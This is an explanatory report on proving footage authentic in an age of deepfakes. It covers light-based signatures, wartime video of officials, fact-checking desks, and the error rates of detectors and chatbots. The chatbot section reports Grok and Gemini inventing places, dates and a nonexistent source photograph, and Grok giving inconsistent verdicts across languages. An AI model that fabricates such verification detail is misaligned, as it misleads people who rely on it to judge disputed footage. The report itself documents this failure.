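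Michael and colleagues assume the forger is an outsider who edits someone else's video. But in the disputes over Netanyahu and Bongo, doubters suspected the people who would own the lamps, and an owner who knows the code could add the right flicker to a synthetic video. Michael and colleagues leave open who should hold the codes. One remedy is to return to Bennett's approach and let a public beacon control the lamps, with hashes published every second or so. No one would then need to hold the code, but nobody seems to have published a test of this combination.

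*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriLight, a device that condenses a speaker's face and lip movements into 150 bits, protects the result with a secret key and projects it onto a podium or wall as invisible changes in light. Software can later read the code from a spectator's video and compare it with the face on screen. Every spectator who films the speech therefore adds another record of the same version.

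In tests that included 257 minutes of filmed speech, VeriLight separated real videos from falsified ones almost perfectly. However, the cameras had to stay still and, without zoom, be within three metres, which in most press rooms means the front row. Schwartz and colleagues aim to catch fakes that pass as real and exclude the liar's dividend, writing, "We do not address the inverse". VeriLight could still help an official whose footage people doubt, because the code would appear in videos filmed by people with no connection to the government. But doubters would need to trust whoever holds the secret key.

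*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a light that alternates between two mixtures of coloured LEDs, which look like the same white to people but slightly different to cameras. Fifteen volunteers reported flicker in 9 percent of trials, against 99 percent for a lamp that varied its brightness. The light carries 128 bits in a ten-second clip, enough for a beacon number. However, sending the number at 15 bits a second takes about eight and a half seconds, which would use up most of a ten-second window.

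### A badge that is hard to draw

Qing and colleagues use a small badge, worn by the speaker, that needs no special lamps. It is made of a ridged plastic sheet over printed stripes. The ridges are 0.508 millimetres apart and the stripes 0.52 millimetres apart, and this slight mismatch produces broad visible bands called moiré fringes. When the badge or the camera moves sideways, the fringes move about 42 times as far as the two layers appear to shift against each other.

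The fringes move in proportion to the badge's movement across the picture, after a correction for the camera turning. Distance affects both equally and cancels out, so a checker needs only the video. The software measures the two movements and computes their correlation, which should be close to 1 in authentic footage.

In 87 phone videos of volunteers, the average correlation was 0.87. Qing and colleagues made fakes by having three video generators continue each video from its first frame. They threw out 229 of the 321 results, mostly because the badge had warped or vanished. The remaining 92 averaged 0.57. The two groups overlap, so any cut-off would misjudge some clips, including real ones.

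Face swapping gets past the badge test because the software changes only the face and leaves the badge alone. Qing and colleagues suggest asking the wearer to wave the badge in front of the face, which would force a face-swapping program either to disturb the fringes or to distort the face around them. Ordinary 3D graphics may be a bigger problem. To check their method, the researchers rendered the badge in Blender, a free animation program that traces the paths of light, and those 70 synthetic clips averaged 0.99, higher than the real ones. A forger could perhaps render such a badge and paste it onto a synthetic speaker. The test therefore catches AI generators that don't calculate optics, but may not catch a forger who uses software that does.

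Other researchers have tried related ideas. In *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (2017), Rahman, Azimpourkivi and colleagues checked whether the movement in a phone video matched the movement of the phone. Their method was over 93 percent accurate on whole videos. *TalkLock* (2023) describes a screen beside the speaker that shows a constantly changing QR code computed from the speech.

The published tests are mostly small, and none involves an official whose footage was in dispute.

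| Method | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|
| Reflections in the eyes | Two people on Zoom, plus simulations |
| Challenges for calls | Voice-cloning software, with early results on video |
| Secretly flickering lamps | Nine real scenes, one with a real audience, plus simulations |
| VeriLight | A prototype device, indoors and outdoors |
| Colour-switching LEDs | A laboratory lightbox with still objects |
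| Moiré badge | Volunteers filmed by phone, plus computer renderings |

### What it costs to appear live in a war

An official who proves his location to the public also reveals it to the enemy. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, took that risk at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, amid rumours that he had fled. On the evening of 25 February 2022, the second day of the invasion, he posted a phone video from the street outside his office in Kyiv. His prime minister and other senior officials stood beside him, and he said they were all there. The next morning he filmed himself in front of the House with Chimaeras, a nearby building covered in sculpted animals, and denied a new rumour that he had told the army to lay down its arms.

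Anyone who knows Kyiv could recognise the place, but the time was less certain. The rumour Zelensky mentioned showed roughly the earliest he could have recorded the video, and the time he posted it showed the latest, some hours later. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, exploited this uncertainty the same day, saying that Zelensky had already left for Lviv and had recorded the videos in advance.

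On 3 March Zelensky met foreign reporters in person in Kyiv. The next day Volodin claimed that Zelensky was in Poland. Volodin didn't explain how the reporters had questioned Zelensky in Kyiv, and he didn't need to, because his audience was mainly in Russia. On 7 March Zelensky posted another video, showing the view from his office window and saying he was not hiding. When a deepfake of him telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared on 16 March, he responded the same day with his own video.

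Later, Zelensky's opponents disputed what such a video meant. In December 2025, after Russia claimed to have captured the town of Kupiansk, he filmed himself beside the sign at its entrance. Without needing to call the video fake, Vladimir Putin replied that the sign stood about a kilometre outside the town and asked why Zelensky had not gone in. Beacons and coded light would not have helped rebut this, because they show when footage was made, not who controls the town.

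What an official has to reveal depends on the rumour. Netanyahu could have disproved rumours of his death by appearing in front of a blank wall with a beacon, but Zelensky had to show that he was in Kyiv because people said he had run away.

Appearing live can be dangerous. In March 2024 a Russian missile hit the port area of Odesa while Zelensky was there with the Greek prime minister, killing five people. It is unclear whether the missile was aimed at the two leaders. A ballistic missile from Iran can reach Israel in roughly twelve minutes, less time than most press conferences last. Reporters who attend and people who live nearby share the risk. In April 2022 Zelensky held a press conference in a Kyiv metro station, which protected everyone in it and was still recognisably Kyiv.

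The usual precaution is to hold back the pictures until the official has left. But this gives a forger the same extra hours, and viewers have only the reporters' word that nobody used them to fake the footage. Bennett's protocol largely avoids the problem, because a hash reveals nothing about the picture and the sender can submit it anonymously. An office could publish hashes every ten seconds from a bunker and release the video the next day, and the window for forgery would still be ten seconds. But the public would have to wait for the video, and rumours could spread in the meantime.

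Bennett also considered people without an office or an internet connection. A sudden event such as a building's collapse sets the earliest possible date for footage of the ruins, because nobody could have filmed them before it. To establish the latest possible date, he imagined someone who has secretly filmed a war crime and has to hide the tape. That person could compute a short hash of the tape, print a thousand copies on slips of paper and scatter them around the neighbourhood. Years later, witnesses could testify to the day they found the slips, which would show that the tape is at least that old. Bennett's slips carried 16 characters. Computers can now search for matches to short hashes, so a modern user should print all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash.

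## The case for independent witnesses and fact-checkers

Bennett's scattered slips of paper prove nothing until somebody testifies to when they found one. The other proofs described so far also depend on someone's word. A camera's signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer behind it, and an open press conference convinces only people who think the reporters are honest. Supporters of independent witnesses therefore argue that people believe footage when they trust its source. Few viewers will examine a file themselves, so an official whose footage is in doubt needs somebody independent to check and vouch for it.

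A trusted intermediary is a third party, such as a news agency, fact-checker or forensic laboratory, that judges whether a recording is real. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a 2024 guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, treats the reputation of these intermediaries as more important than any tool. The experts it consulted said that people will believe a newsroom's ruling on a disputed recording only if its ordinary coverage is rigorous.

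Amateurs judge footage mostly by how it looks. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members guess whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts with a known answer, the forum as a whole was right 72 percent of the time. It mistook 55 of the 166 real items for AI, and such mistakes became more likely over the year. Only 4 percent of the comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, which professionals usually do first. Members post items they expect to be hard, so the forum may do better on ordinary footage.

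### Checking a clip from a Tehran street

During the June 2025 war, many people online dismissed an authentic video of an Israeli rocket hitting a busy Tehran street as AI-generated propaganda, according to EDMO's *The First AI War*. Suppose a similar clip appears on 1 March 2026, said to have been filmed at midday that day, and people call it AI-generated. A verification desk would do roughly the following.

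Fact-checkers start by looking for the earliest copy of a clip. They run still frames through a reverse image search and follow reposts back to the first account. If the caption dates the clip to 1 March but it was online before then, the caption is false. The first copy is usually the sharpest, and it may lead to the person who filmed it. Chatbots are a poor substitute for this search. *Israel-Iran-US Conflict* (Chandra, 2026) describes how Grok placed one viral video in Pakistan in 2014, Kabul in 2021 and Iran in 2026, within 24 hours.

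Next, the desk looks for other angles, because an explosion in a busy street usually has several witnesses. Other angles existed for real photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square, in eastern Tehran, on 1 March 2026. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist called the pictures "very likely all AI-generated" and posted coloured "heatmaps" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT as proof. But a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position, with different victims in view, so a forger would have had to invent the scene twice and make the two versions agree.

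The desk works out where a clip was filmed by comparing the buildings and signs in it with satellite pictures. European broadcasters did this together for the school in Minab. EBU Spotlight reports that satellite images showed two Revolutionary Guard buildings nearby with identifiable signs in Farsi, and that eyewitness videos confirmed the area.

Shadows and weather help date footage. On 1 March the midday sun stands about 47 degrees above the horizon in Tehran, so a five-metre lamp post casts a shadow of about 4.7 metres. In mid-June the sun is at about 78 degrees and the shadow is only 1.1 metres long. A long midday shadow would therefore rule out recycled footage of the June 2025 strikes. The desk must also check the shadow's direction, because a June shadow reaches 4.7 metres about three hours before or after midday, when it points almost due west or east instead of north. Shadows cannot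 distinguish 1 March from mid-October, when the sun follows nearly the same path, but weather records might.

The desk also tries to reach the person who filmed the clip and asks for the original file and the shots taken before and after it. Erfan Kouchari, who took the disputed Niloofar Square pictures, posted his original and edited versions side by side. Both showed the same three people in identical positions, but the original was in natural light and the edited version was heavily processed. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) obtained authentic footage of Israel's strike on Tehran's Evin prison directly from an individual. Israel's foreign minister had posted a video showing a neat precision strike, which was probably AI-generated.

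Such contact can be dangerous. Alimardani and Rigot report that after the Iranian protests of January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone who had protest footage. A desk may have to keep the person's name secret, and then readers must trust the desk that the person exists.

Forensic specialists may then examine the file, and much of their work is interpretation. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video submitted as evidence against protesters in Georgia. A detection tool flagged it as AI because it contained blurred areas and a red circle, which the experts recognised as ordinary editing. Another specialist, İlke Demir, who runs the start-up Cauth AI, thought that the Niloofar Square heatmaps were themselves AI-generated, because their legend read "Low / High / Map".

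Finally, the desk publishes its reasoning, because a bare verdict of "authentic" is just another claim to take on trust. If it shows its satellite matches, its shadow calculation and links to footage from the other angles, a sceptic can repeat the work. Wojciak and anlen note that fact-checkers increasingly ask forensic experts for this kind of detail, even when a fake is obvious.

### What makes a witness independent

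Ten outlets that run the same official handout count as one witness. Suppose a government lies about one video in ten. Ten outlets that repeat its account will all be wrong one time in ten. Two unconnected witnesses who are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong only one time in a hundred, though in practice witnesses are rarely completely unconnected.

Kouchari's and Vakili's photographs of Niloofar Square are only partly independent. Kouchari was working for Iran's state-affiliated Student News Network, and the same wire service distributed both photographers' pictures. Together, the pictures are strong evidence that the scene took place, but much weaker evidence about anything the wire service or the Iranian authorities might have arranged, such as which victims photographers could reach and which pictures went out.

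A witness's confirmation is worth most when the witness would have been unlikely to give it if the footage were fake. Confirmation from an opponent is therefore usually stronger evidence than confirmation from an ally, who might vouch for a fake. This is why it mattered that Aung San Suu Kyi's lawyers gave the account of the Myanmar minister's testimony. The table applies this test to the claim in March 2026 that Netanyahu was alive.

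| Who confirms it | What they would probably have done if he had been dead | What the confirmation adds |
|---|---|---|
| His own office | Possibly claimed that he was alive | Little |
| Ten outlets running his office's video | Repeated the office's claim | Nothing beyond the office's word |
| The US ambassador | Possibly kept an ally's secret | Something, since he staked his reputation on it |
| Competing foreign reporters who questioned him in person | Reported it, since it would have been an enormous story | A great deal |
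| An Iranian official | Announced it | Most of all |

The ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and the foreign reporters could all say that they had been in a room with Netanyahu. But Huckabee spoke for a wartime ally, while it is hard to see why reporters from rival organisations and several countries would all keep the same secret. Reporters have weaknesses too, because they may need the government's permission to work in the country. A French radio correspondent lost that permission in Gabon.

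Forensic opinions can also be less independent than they appear, because reporters tend to call the same few experts. Hany Farid or his company, GetReal Security, assessed the Bongo address, the Gaza aid-site clip and the Netanyahu videos. His record is a good reason to consult him, but ten articles that quote him do not provide ten independent opinions.

### Who does the checking in 2026

The largest desks belong to news organisations. AFP does fact-checking in 26 languages for Facebook, according to Chopra. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify posted daily threads during the Iran war, debunking fakes and confirming real footage. In April 2026 he helped debunk an AI picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets that a pro-Israel commentator had presented as evidence of the real killings of protesters that January.

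Fact-checking desks increasingly share the work. European public broadcasters check claims jointly through EBU Spotlight. In a webinar reported by Chandra, Saja Mortada, who manages a network of Arab fact-checkers, said that "working in isolation is not an option at all" because false claims cross borders so quickly. Sharing also has risks. One desk's mistake can spread through the network, and desks that adopt another desk's finding add no independent confirmation.

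Small newsrooms can turn to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023 and which examined Netanyahu's café video for BOOM. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can submit suspicious material through an online form, according to the GIJN guide, which warns that capacity is limited. The project's manager at the time, shirin anlen, told GIJN that the force was less likely to take requests from papers such as the Guardian, which have their own investigators. It then had 15 teams and about 40 experts from research and industry, some of whom specialised in video, images or sound. The force's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, describes its cases as some of the hardest deepfakes and claims of deepfakes.

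WITNESS promises "timely" analysis on its *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* page but gives no deadline. The café verdict took five days, including the time BOOM spent on its own reporting.

According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* (2025), sound recordings made up 64 percent of the Force's cases in its first two years, videos 31 percent and images 5 percent. In 36 percent of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results, partly because of heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. In 33 percent, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. WITNESS gives no total, but nearly all the percentages match fractions of 36, so they may describe only a few dozen cases.

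The Force has confirmed real recordings as well as exposing fakes. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake, the Force's experts found it authentic. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2025) admit that this finding was hard to support with evidence, because proving a lack of manipulation is harder than finding manipulation. An expert can point to a melted hand, but one who finds nothing wrong can only list the tests. A positive case needs other evidence. When somebody leaked a recording said to be of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, a linguist and native Spanish speaker helped to confirm it from the speech rhythms and grammar.

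Mahsa Alimardani told the webinar that specialists within the Force had contradicted one another and that the science and the tools were "quite unreliable", even though the reputation of her organisation, WITNESS, depends on its verdicts. This weakens any claim that rests on forensic review alone, but not one that is also supported by a second camera and a confirmed location.

WITNESS opened its first regional version of the Force in Brazil in September 2026, ahead of the October elections (WITNESS, *News and Events*). But Castellanos and Santos (2026), two WITNESS staff members, still conclude in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that reliable detection is out of reach for the people who need it most.

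University researchers and forensic companies such as GetReal provide much of the specialist analysis. NBC and PolitiFact both consulted GetReal or its co-founder, and reported the company's conclusions after also checking the place and date. This division of labour makes sense because a laboratory can judge whether the pixels look manipulated, but somebody else has to find out who filmed the clip and whether the caption is true.

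### The Princess of Wales's photograph

In March 2024, news agencies showed they were willing to act against a respectable official source. Catherine, Princess of Wales, had not appeared in public since Christmas. She had undergone abdominal surgery in January, and rumours about her health were widespread. On 10 March, Kensington Palace released a photograph of her with her three children and said her husband, Prince William, had taken it.

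*Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo that stoked speculation* (Melley and Lawless, 2024) reports that the Associated Press distributed the picture, then withdrew it after its staff looked more closely and found that the source had manipulated it. Princess Charlotte's left hand, for instance, did not line up. Poynter (2024) reports that AP sent its clients a "kill order", an instruction to remove the picture, within hours of its release. Reuters, AFP and Getty also withdrew it that Sunday. The British agency PA asked the palace for an explanation and withdrew the picture on Monday when none came.

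The princess then apologised for the confusion and said that, like many amateur photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing. The palace refused to release the original. According to the NZ Herald, Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, told the BBC that the major agencies had all asked for it and received no reply. He said AFP no longer considered the palace a trusted source. Mediaite's *Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP* adds that the agency's previous kill notices had concerned pictures from the North Korean and Iranian state news agencies.

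The agencies enforced a stricter rule than a ban on fakes. A source may not alter the content of a news picture and must be able to explain any alteration, so nobody needed to show that AI was involved. AP did not suggest that the photograph was fake, and the family had presumably stood in front of a camera. Without the original, outsiders could not tell how much the princess had changed. By asking for it, the agencies put the burden of proof on the palace, which had the file and could easily have provided it.

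The case also shows how intermediaries can fail. The agencies distributed the picture before examining it closely, because the palace had supplied family photographs for years without trouble. When they withdrew it, the rumours grew worse, and in the short run their strict checking made a woman recovering from surgery look as if she had something to hide. The longer-term benefit is harder to measure, but people have more reason to believe an agency that accepts a prime minister's picture if it has publicly rejected one from a palace.

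### Closed borders, handouts and borrowed names

Independent witnesses need access to the scene, or at least to someone who was there. After 28 February 2026, internet traffic in Iran fell to about 1 percent of its normal level, according to anlen and Alimardani. Satellite image companies also restricted images of the Middle East. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that this significantly delayed verification. In the United Arab Emirates, which has strict rules on what people may post, some well-known Germans said they had deleted material because they were unsure what was allowed. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, adds that the costs of visual investigation are rising while access to footage shrinks.

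Fakes spread when reliable information is scarce. Chopra (2026) reports in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that the watchdog NewsGuard found seven AI-generated protest videos, with a combined 3.5 million views, during the Iranian protests of January 2026. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. In Sudan, fact-checkers have trouble getting reliable information from official sources, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), and rumours about deepfakes also spread offline, where online corrections may never reach the people who hear them.

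When reporters cannot get in, they depend on whoever can, often one of the warring parties. Iran's state media had the means to document civilians killed by foreign strikes, but nobody had comparable means to document the protesters killed by Iran's own security forces in January. An agency that authenticates every picture it receives will therefore still publish far more evidence of some deaths than of others, and readers who notice the imbalance may wrongly conclude that the pictures are fake.

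Accusers can also target the intermediary. On 9 March 2026 the New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said that the image was "manufactured", in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. The thread included an error level analysis, which saves a picture again with a known amount of compression and maps how much each part changes. Pasted-in areas can stand out on the map. But the account had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still in view, so the map mostly showed the effects of taking a screenshot. The journalist Craig Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented normal compression.

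This tactic works against the best-known newsrooms because it imitates what they do. Their maps and annotated images persuade readers who cannot judge the method, and anyone can produce something similar. Chopra reports that operations linked to Russia have also impersonated the BBC itself. *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, a guide from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), counts at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. Viewers who trust a familiar presenter then have to ask whether the presenter is real. Newsrooms can partly address this by publishing each check on their own websites, where readers can confirm that it is genuine.

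Platforms have meanwhile withdrawn some of their support. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", a charge its supporters strongly reject. Meta replaced it with a version of X's Community Notes, whose volunteers can link to a good investigation but are unlikely to telephone a photographer in Tehran or ask a palace for an original file. The programme continues elsewhere, including in the European Union, Asia and Latin America, and AFP still takes part. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, has warned that extending Community Notes beyond the United States could endanger people living under repression or in conflict.

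## The case for detection tools, and how often they call real footage fake

Checking a disputed clip by hand takes skilled people, time and often a contact near the scene, while a detector needs only the file. The person who filmed it can stay anonymous and did not have to own a signing camera or keep the original. Detectors return an answer in seconds, so a desk with hundreds of clips can run them all and have a person check the suspicious ones first. For a clip forwarded from a stranger's old phone, detection may be the only technical method available.

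Detectors are also useful against forgers who run open-source generators on their own computers, since they can leave out manifests and watermarks. Young and colleagues see detection as the main defence in such cases.

Without detection tools, most people have to trust their eyes, which works badly. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026 and found that people generally did about as well as chance at spotting AI. Video seems no easier. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested clips of one person speaking to camera, making an official statement or giving an interview. Viewers recognised 76.0 percent of the real clips as real and took the rest, about one in four, for AI.

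A good detector should beat that easily. Young and colleagues guess that proprietary detectors could be about 95 percent accurate if the developers know the generator and nobody has tried to fool the software. They cite much weaker results for off-the-shelf image detectors. On difficult test sets, fewer than 70 percent of the pictures those tools flagged were AI-generated.

### How a detector learns, and what upsets it

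A detector trains on real and synthetic examples, adjusting its internal settings until the two groups get different scores. Developers usually don't tell it what to look for. After training, they choose the score above which a clip counts as AI-generated.

Much of what a detector finds is invisible to people. Generators leave faint regularities in the finest detail of a picture, and some detectors depend on them. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Perception Gap* that social media compression damages this fine detail most. Before compression, a detector they tested, WaveRep, had a 93 percent chance of giving a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. After five rounds of compression, like those a clip goes through when people repost it, the chance was close to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

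Compression can also make real footage look fake. In some training collections, the real and generated videos differed in frame rate or file format, so a detector can score well by learning the format instead of the signs of AI generation. It may then flag a genuine clip because a platform converted it to a format that the training fakes had used. Ordinary camera faults probably cause false alarms too. Liu and colleagues list autofocus that keeps searching for focus, colour fringes, grain in low light and skewed moving objects, all of which look a little like a generator's mistakes. A phone video of a night-time air strike could have all of these faults. A problem of this kind probably caused the 96.9 percent score for a genuine Netanyahu video, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of that error.

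Cropping can also make fakes easier or harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 126 posts in which an AI picture appears alongside captions, buttons or other pictures. A detector called AIDE caught 12 percent of the fakes in the original posts, and 35 percent after the researchers cropped out everything else. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed more than half of the cropped pictures made by Meta's own generator.

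Photographing a fake from a screen puts a real camera's noise and blur on top of the generator's traces. One detector, B-Free, was 97 percent accurate on a standard set of AI pictures and real photographs, but only 72 percent accurate on a set that included pictures sent through platforms or captured again from a screen.

Detectors work less well on images from new generators because they weren't trained on them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports a test of existing detectors on about 21,700 images from 2023 to 2025, half of them AI images flagged by X's Community Notes. The detectors caught a smaller share of the fakes from each later year, while the share of real images they wrongly called fake stayed about the same.

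Some forgers also attack the detector by making small changes to a fake until its score drops. Young and colleagues cite research in which such attacks pushed detection below 70 percent, and sometimes below 30. Training a detector on examples of the attacks helps. In Microsoft's own experiments, this training cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41 percent to 2 percent.

### Tests on war footage, crises and official statements

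Several research groups published tests in 2026 that come much closer to wartime conditions than the older ones did.

Liu and colleagues assembled 10,000 videos, including crime, disaster, surveillance and war footage. About 30 percent were real. They compressed every video up to 20 times, using settings measured on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X, and ran 18 detectors. When each detector's threshold was strict enough to flag only 1 percent of the real clips, none caught more than 15 percent of the fakes.

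At the developers' settings, the 18 detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. The detector with the lowest rate also passed nearly every fake, and the one with the highest flagged everything. All 18 are research tools with published code, so commercial services may do better. People who judged a sample of 22 clips called about one in three of the real ones AI-generated, and specialists did no better than students.

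Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, made fakes as a forger might well make them, by taking a real picture of an event and generating what happens next. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and used nine generators to continue the clips from their first frames, producing 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors that had done fairly well to very well on public test sets performed close to chance on these. The researchers also simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media. AI models specially trained for detection caught an average of 46.0 percent of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4 percent after it.

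Shykula and colleagues' clips of official statements and interviews are the closest match to the Netanyahu and Bongo videos. The leading deepfake detectors also performed close to chance on these 271 real and 2,420 synthetic clips.

The most useful test of false positives, by Yu and colleagues, used still images. They gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, many supporting false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Public affairs and conflict made up the largest category. The 24 tools they tested called between 1.4 and 49.5 percent of the genuine photographs fake. Ten detectors that analyse only the picture averaged 11.6 percent false positives and caught just 28 percent of the fakes.

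Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as though a fire hazard had been cleared. For 17 of the 20 pairs of original and slightly edited pictures, most of the tools accepted both versions as real.

### What a flag is worth

A false-positive rate of 5 percent sounds small. To find out how often a flag is wrong, though, one also needs to know how many of the tested clips are fake. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, combines the two:

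P(fake | flag) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of fakes it catches), f is its false-positive rate, and p is the share of fakes among the clips before anyone runs the detector.

Suppose a newsroom tests 10,000 clips, of which 1,000 are fake. Its detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips, roughly what Microsoft's estimate would mean if the detector erred equally often on both. It flags 950 fakes and 450 of the 9,000 real clips, so 32 percent of the 1,400 flagged clips are real.

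The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on what proportion of the clips are fake. It would be 5 percent if half the clips were fake and 84 percent if one in a hundred were.

The table shows the same calculation for real tools, each time with 1,000 fakes among 10,000 items. The video error rates come from Liu and colleagues, and the image error rates come from Yu and colleagues.

| Tool | Tested on | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of fakes among items that pass |
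|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | – | 95% | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| D3 | Video | 73.9% | 43.9% | 84% | 4.9% |
| Skyra-RL | Video | 27.5% | 2.5% | 45% | 7.6% |
| WaveRep | Video | 11.9% | 0.5% | 27% | 9.0% |
| FakeVLM | Images | 66.5% | 49.5% | 87% | 6.9% |
| B-Free | Images | 36.3% | 3.1% | 44% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Images | 60.0% | 1.6% | 19% | 4.3% |

The last column is the relevant one for someone trying to prove that footage is real. Before any test, 10 percent of the items are fake. WaveRep almost never flags a real clip as fake, but it also misses most fakes, so a clean result only lowers the chance of a fake from 10 percent to 9. An official's truthful statement that a detector found no sign of AI may therefore be very weak evidence that the footage is real.

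The formula also applies to a single clip, where p is the probability that the clip is fake, given all the other evidence. Suppose a careful viewer of Netanyahu's café video had concluded from the café's own pictures and the date on the till that the chance of a fake was about 1 in 100. A flag from the imaginary detector would raise that to about 16 percent. That would be a reason to look again, but the video would still very probably be real.

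### Shopping for a verdict

There are many detectors, some of them free, and a person can try one after another until one gives the desired answer. If ten independent detectors each have a 5 percent false-positive rate, a real clip's chance of passing all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one will call it fake. At the 11.6 percent average false-positive rate of Yu and colleagues' picture-only detectors, that chance would be about 71 percent.

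These figures are somewhat too high because real detectors are not independent. Developers train them on similar material, so if one misclassifies a clip, the next is more likely to do the same. But a determined doubter has more than ten tries, because the same video exists as an original, a repost, a screen recording and many cropped stills, and each can get a different score.

The people who circulated the 96.9 percent score ignored tools that had found the opposite, and those who shared the high scores for the Myanmar minister's confession did much the same. They weren't necessarily dishonest. Information warfare analyst Tal Hagin told BOOM that "people start with a conclusion already in mind" and then look for any evidence that fits it. Someone sure that a video is fake will dismiss nine clean results as software errors.

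A government that has released a fake could also easily find a detector that labels it real, since several of the tools in Liu and colleagues' test labeled more than 95 percent of the fakes as real.

The obvious defence is to choose the tools before seeing any results and then publish every result. Agreement between tools is also more informative than a single flag. If ten detectors were independent, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance that six or more would flag the same real clip would be about three in a million. Detectors' mistakes overlap, so the true chance is much higher, and nobody can calculate it without testing those tools together.

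### Chatbots as judges

During the Iran war, many people asked a chatbot instead of a detector. Judged only by accuracy on a fixed test, this was a defensible choice. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, eight general-purpose AI models of the kind behind chatbots, given the same short prompt, did better on average than the specialised detectors. The general-purpose models caught 52 percent of the fakes and flagged 5.6 percent of the genuine photographs as fake. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result.

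Part of the models' advantage came from material surrounding the picture, such as watermarks. GPT-5.6 rejected an AI-generated train scene because of the watermark from the video generator Sora, but accepted the same scene after the researchers cropped the watermark out. Across the 126 posts, cropping cut the share of fakes that GPT-5.6 caught from 62 percent to 34 percent. The models also used information about events. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may already have encountered pictures that fact-checkers had exposed.

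These advantages shrink in the first hour after a new clip appears, when no fact-check exists and the surrounding text may come from people who are guessing. False captions can also mislead a model that takes clues from them, as when Grok treated a doubter's label as evidence that the café video was fake.

A chatbot's verdict is weaker evidence than a detector's mainly because nobody can measure the chatbot's error rate in everyday use. A detector normally returns the same score each time for the same file, so researchers can run thousands of files and count the mistakes. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, the language and the earlier conversation. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh found that Grok gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English about footage of the war. Yu and colleagues' figures come from a fixed prompt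 with no earlier conversation, so they don't apply to a public argument on X.

Chatbots also invent supporting detail. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok described genuine video of a Scottish building fire as showing firefighters in Israel, and called a real photograph of the same fire AI-generated. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) gave Gemini an AI picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly called the picture artificial, but it named the golf club and claimed that somebody had inserted Grimace into a real photograph from March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph.

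An invented date and place can be more misleading than a bare score of 96.9 percent, because they suggest that somebody has checked, while the score at least looks like a machine's output.

### Watermark readers

A watermark reader does a narrower job than a detector, because it only looks for a mark that a generator added on purpose.

Fact-checkers used this method on the fakes from the French riots of October 2026. Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, reports that the picture of the stripped elderly couple carried a SynthID watermark and that OpenAI's checking tool confirmed that OpenAI software had made it. The aerial view of Paris in flames also had the watermark. Summers also points to errors in the picture of the couple, where two background heads merged and one figure had no legs. The person behind the account that first posted it had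 admitted to the BBC that it was AI-generated, and the Paris prosecutor's office had no report of such an attack.

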